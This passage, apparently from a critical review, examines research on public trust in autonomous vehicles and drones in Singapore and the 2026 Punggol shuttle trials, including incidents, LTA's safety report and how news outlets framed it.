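| Integrity | Accountability, objectivity, rigour, transparency | The same, plus promptness | The same, plus promptness and independence |
| Additions to the model | Collaboration, public communication | Collaboration, public communication, acclaim | Affiliation |

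Acclaim means reputation and wealth. Participants thought that a rich developer could keep going for another 10 or 20 years, and Goh and Ho suggest that they may have been thinking of a local company that had stopped developing AVs because of the cost. Affiliation means professional ties with organisations that have the expertise. It appears to be based on one non-driver's comment that partnerships with developers would make reporting more rigorous. Many other participants wanted media organisations to be independent or to declare paid partnerships, so a newspaper that followed either view could lose the trust of people who held the other.

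Some of these qualities attract trust without doing much to justify it. Wealth may keep a company in business, but it doesn't ensure that its cars are safe. Participants also counted persuasiveness as a strength in media organisations, and some drivers said that personal stories about the benefits of AVs could win trust. Persuasive coverage and personal stories could therefore increase trust without the vehicles becoming any safer. Goh and Ho's dimensions describe what makes an organisation seem trustworthy to the public, but deciding whether it deserves trust takes other evidence, such as crash records and independent audits.

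Focus group participants said a lot about integrity, although only ability mattered in the surveys. They wanted policymakers to declare conflicts of interest and admit failures, and they distrusted developers who would try to escape blame. This finding partly reflects the method, since Goh looked for the three established dimensions first when coding the transcripts. But the participants' examples were specific, and the focus group and survey results are compatible.

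A regression finds only what distinguishes people who plan to fly from people who don't. If nearly everyone in Singapore currently assumes that engineers are honest, trust in their honesty would vary little between respondents and could not predict much, even if nearly everyone considered honesty essential. If a company hid the cause of a crash, opinions of its honesty could start to differ widely and might then predict very well who was still willing to board.

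## News coverage and the launch of autonomous vehicles

In 2023 hardly anyone in Singapore had met an engineer who builds air taxis or watched an air taxi carry passengers, so people's trust in either must have come from somewhere else. Ho's team thinks that much of it came from the news. Their case for communicating with the public before a launch has four steps:

1. Before a technology is in use, most people know it mainly through the news.
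2. People who pay more attention to that news have more trust in the AI system and in its engineers.
3. People with more trust are more accepting.
4. Authorities and companies should therefore start communicating before the launch.

### From attention to acceptance

Cheung and Ho support the claim about news with earlier studies in which people had mostly learned about drones from mainstream media. But there was little coverage of delivery drones in Singapore. To check its tone, Cheung and Ho collected every article on delivery drones that *The Straits Times*, *Business Times Singapore* and *Singaporean Government News* published in the five years before the survey closed. They found 39, or about one every seven weeks across all three.

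Yet respondents rated their attention to news about delivery drones at 2.92 on average, on a scale from 1 ("no attention at all") to 5 ("a lot of attention"). Television, social media and foreign outlets may have carried more coverage, but people would struggle to pay moderate attention to so little news. Many respondents were probably reporting a general interest in technology. If so, the link between attention and trust may have little to do with the content of the articles.

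Ho's team measured attention to the news, which is the mental effort a person puts into it. Exposure is contact with the news, which researchers often measure in time spent. Someone who irons shirts in front of the television news every evening has a lot of exposure but may give it very little attention. The team's results therefore don't show that publishing more stories would make people more accepting.

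Two coders rated the tone of the 39 articles, agreed perfectly, and found that most were neutral or positive. Cheung and Ho used this result to justify predicting that people who paid more attention to coverage would be more supportive. They expect this link only where coverage is at least neutral. That condition is sensible, but the survey could not test it because everyone in the sample had the same mostly neutral or positive coverage. The coders also did not rate television or social media, which are two of the four sources in the survey's attention questions.

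The drone papers fairly consistently link attention to news with trust. In the 2023 survey, attention to AI news was associated with a stronger belief that AI can be explained, which was in turn associated with more trust and more support for passenger drones. For delivery drones, the coefficient for news attention fell from .31 to .11 as source credibility and perceived risks and benefits were added to the model. News may build support partly by making scientists and regulators more credible, but the drop could also occur because people who already trust scientists enjoy reading about drones.

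A panel study, in which researchers survey the same people at least twice, would help separate these explanations. It could show whether people who paid more attention in the first round gained more trust by the second than others who started with the same level of trust. It would not be conclusive, since a new job at a technology company, for example, could raise both attention and trust between rounds.

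Cheung and Ho note that attention to news predicted willingness to use autonomous vehicles, but not support for nuclear energy or for new kinds of fish feed.

The link between trust and acceptance is better supported, at least for trust in the system's performance and the engineers' ability. But correlations are not enough to support the practical conclusion, which assumes that news changes trust, that trust changes acceptance, and that a government campaign would work the way ordinary news does. People who trust a newspaper's report on drones may well be warier of a government brochure.

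### The framing experiment

The 2021 experiment removes some of this uncertainty because Ho's team chose what people read. Ho reports that messages with consistent frames produced stronger attitudes and support, while messages with contradictory frames left people with more neutral views.

According to Tech Xplore, people who had read about the dangers of driverless cars viewed them less favourably even when they also saw a positive post. One such post described the high-paying jobs that AVs could create, and another described how a car could use data to remember its owner's schedule. Ho concludes that safety messages have a stronger effect than economic ones, though the public accounts of the experiment don't include the size of the difference.

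Ho's tentative explanation is that AI is poor at judgements involving human values and moral rights, which may make it dangerous when a crash is unavoidable. A simpler possible explanation is that a crash could kill the reader, while the new jobs would mostly go to other people.

Both explanations may be unnecessary, because people often give bad news more weight than good news, whatever the subject. Tech Xplore describes a comparison between a negative message about safety and positive messages about jobs and data, so the messages differ in both tone and topic. It would be more informative to compare a reassuring post about safety with an alarming post about job losses. If the reassuring post had more influence, safety would be the reason. If the alarming post did, the experiment would mostly show that bad news is powerful, and telling people that AVs are safe might achieve less than Ho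 hopes.

NTU Singapore's *Safety concerns determine level of public support for driverless vehicles* (2021) restated the finding as a claim that support for driverless vehicles "hinges on how safe they are". But the experiment varied what people read about safety, not how safe the cars were. A car with an excellent record could still lose support after a frightening post.

Ho also writes that framing effects on attitudes "do not last" and that new information easily challenges them, but gives no time span. Ho therefore concludes that communicators should worry less about being first and should keep supplying small pieces of new information. Ho bases this partly on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a new belief contradicts an old one, and points out that people can relieve it by changing their minds. But they can also relieve it by dismissing the new information, so the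 theory doesn't clearly support Ho's advice. A simpler argument for the advice is that messages need repeating because their effects fade.

If the effect of a message fades, a campaign run two years before a launch may have little influence by the time the vehicles arrive, which would weaken the case for early communication. The experiment supports communicating throughout a launch more than communicating ahead of it.

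### Advice for a launch

Ho mainly advises policymakers to address safety, keep informing people, and consult them. The consultation goes beyond public relations, because Ho wants it to happen even after all the safety measures are in place. Before any large-scale launch, people's moral and ethical concerns should influence how developers build the technology.

In Tan and Ho's 2022 focus groups, parents, older adults and disabled people wanted communication channels that they could easily reach and that would address their concerns. They also wanted communication to prove that the technology was safe and reliable, and to include a diverse range of commuters. Nobody has tested whether meeting these requests would make them more willing to board an autonomous vehicle.

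In *To embrace or not to embrace?*, an independent study from Singapore, Chng, Anowar and Cheah (2021) came to similar conclusions. They used a survey and a citizen debate, and found that the public wanted clarity about liability and assurance that testing was rigorous. Better communication can help assure people about testing, but clarifying liability may need a change in the law.

In 2024 Ho suggested that policymakers could "leverage positive news media reporting" to encourage acceptance of passenger drones. That advice is in some tension with Cheung and Ho's warning two years later that persuasion can backfire if people see it as manipulative, and that acceptance without understanding may be unethical.

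The warning about backfiring is only practical, so it gives a government no reason to avoid manipulation that nobody notices. The ethical objection is stronger because it applies even when the persuasion works. Cheerful newspaper features could raise support for an unsafe air taxi just as much as for a safe one.

The two positions are compatible if "leverage" means giving reporters accurate information, including bad results, and letting favourable coverage follow where the facts justify it, but not if it means choosing only the favourable facts. Such selection would be especially tempting in Singapore, where people trust the authorities and the press is mostly neutral or positive about AI, but it would put that trust at risk. In the focus groups on trustworthiness, people wanted media organisations to be independent and policymakers to admit failures, and a government that used the press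 for promotion would meet neither expectation.

### The trials in Punggol

In 2026 AVs began carrying the public in Punggol, a residential town in north-eastern Singapore. Grab and WeRide operate some of the shuttles, and ComfortDelGro and Pony.ai operate the rest.

In *Speech by Ms Sun Xueling Senior Minister of State for Transport*, Sun described how local advisers had spoken to residents and the two operators before the launch to choose the routes. This consultation is useful but narrower than what Ho recommends, because helping to decide whether a shuttle stops at the polyclinic does not give residents a say in how it should drive near children.

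Selected residents started riding in January. According to MustShareNews' *First autonomous shuttle route opens for community rides in Punggol*, the rides were meant to gather feedback and to let safety operators, the onboard staff who can take control, practise with passengers. On 17 January, a ComfortDelGro shuttle without passengers hit a road divider. Malay Mail's *Autopilot off, oops! Singapore self-driving car kisses road divider during human takeover* (2026) reports that the shuttle had detected a small object and prompted its safety operator to intervene, and that it hit the divider after the operator took over. ComfortDelGro paused its trials.

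Grab began offering the public free rides on its shuttles on 1 April. Samuel Chng, who also led the 2021 study of the survey and citizen debate, argued in The Straits Times' *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point* (2026) that the rides were meant to build trust through familiarity. By July the Land Transport Authority (LTA), which regulates the trials, was describing feedback as "overwhelmingly positive", according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026).

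On 5 November, a Grab vehicle testing a new route nearly hit a girl. Chen (2026), in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl*, describes a video in which the vehicle turns left at a junction as the girl steps off the kerb. The lights were green for both. The girl stopped, the vehicle drove past in front of her, and a woman pulled her away. LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions until it had finished investigating.

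LTA also explained that, according to preliminary data, the vehicle had detected both pedestrians and tracked them continuously, and that it braked and steered away once the girl began to cross. The safety operator then took over. Ho's surveys link greater trust to the belief that AI can be explained, but this explanation could easily have the opposite effect. A parent may worry more about a vehicle that detected the child and turned anyway than about one whose sensor failed. LTA's reminder to pedestrians to wait until traffic has completely stopped may not have reassured that parent either, since the girl had a green light.

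Four days later, CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reported that residents, particularly parents of young children, were worried but open to the trials continuing. Tan and Ho had included such parents in their focus groups as possible passengers. Parents in Punggol also had reason to worry about their children, who walk to school across roads that the shuttles use. Ho's measures of willingness and intention to ride don't measure how people feel about crossing the road in front of an AV.

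The video had more than 260,000 views when Chen reported on it, about seven times the number of passenger rides that AVs had provided in Singapore in the first nine months of the year. Both numbers can count the same person more than once, but the comparison suggests that media will continue to shape opinion after a launch, even though some people can now judge the vehicles for themselves. Much of that influence may come from short clips on social media, which people can see without deliberately paying attention to news about AVs, so Ho's questions about attention would probably not measure it.

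### One safety report, several headlines

LTA published its first quarterly report on AVs on 4 December. It said the report should give the public an "evidence-based and data-driven understanding" of how the vehicles perform (Wong, 2026, *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*). The next report is due by February. Regular publication is close to what Ho recommends, and the reports avoid supplying only good news because they include incidents.

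Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports that 30 approved vehicles had provided 35,600 passenger rides. Three incidents occurred in the third quarter and four more between October and 3 December, all without injuries. LTA found the AVs not at fault in two of the seven and is reviewing the others with the operators.

News outlets framed this report differently. Wong's headline in *The Business Times* called the rides "accident-free", while CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* (2026), published the same day, put the incidents first. Lianhe Zaobao's *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告 今年来七起事故未造成人员伤亡* (2026) called the seven events 事故, which usually means "accidents", and added that they had caused no casualties. The list of seven starts in July, so it omits the January collision with the divider, which is also hard to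 reconcile with "accident-free". A coder rating the tone of these headlines would probably not give them all the same score.

The record is too short to show that the vehicles are safe. When something has not happened in a given distance, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by that distance:

3 / 189,300 km ≈ 1 injury per 63,000 km

The true injury rate could therefore be close to zero or almost as high as one per 63,000 km, which is far worse than ordinary human driving. Safety operators on board also prevent some accidents, so the record reflects both the software and its human supervisors. Authorities that follow Ho's advice to put safety first will have to admit for some time that they have little evidence of how safe the vehicles are.

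Lianhe Zaobao reports that LTA surveyed 2,330 riders in the third quarter. Of these, 98% felt safe and 98% would recommend the service, and the average rating was 4.8 out of 5. By contrast, average willingness to use a driverless car was only slightly positive in Ho's 2018 survey.

LTA's survey does not show that riding in AVs has won the public over, because it covered only people who had already chosen to board, whereas Ho's team surveyed a broad sample of residents. LTA's results left out anyone too nervous to try a shuttle and anyone who objects to the shuttles only as a pedestrian. LTA also finished the survey before the near miss. CNA's interviews have the opposite weakness, since they took place within days of a frightening event. The residents a reporter selects are also not a representative sample.

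The events in Punggol fit Ho's emphasis on safety, but they are a poor test of it. After a vehicle nearly hits a child, people will talk about safety even if other things usually matter more to them. A better test would have been to survey the same residents before and after 5 November, including people who never ride, and ask about safety, cost, convenience and trust in LTA. Another survey some months later could show whether the effect of the video faded as quickly as Ho says the effects of blog posts do.

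LTA's next rider survey will be a poor measure of residents' confidence in the vehicles. If the video frightened some passengers into staying away, only the more confident ones will answer, and the share who feel safe could remain at 98% even as confidence falls among residents. The number of rides would be more likely to show a loss of confidence, provided that LTA allows for changes in fares, routes and the number of vehicles.
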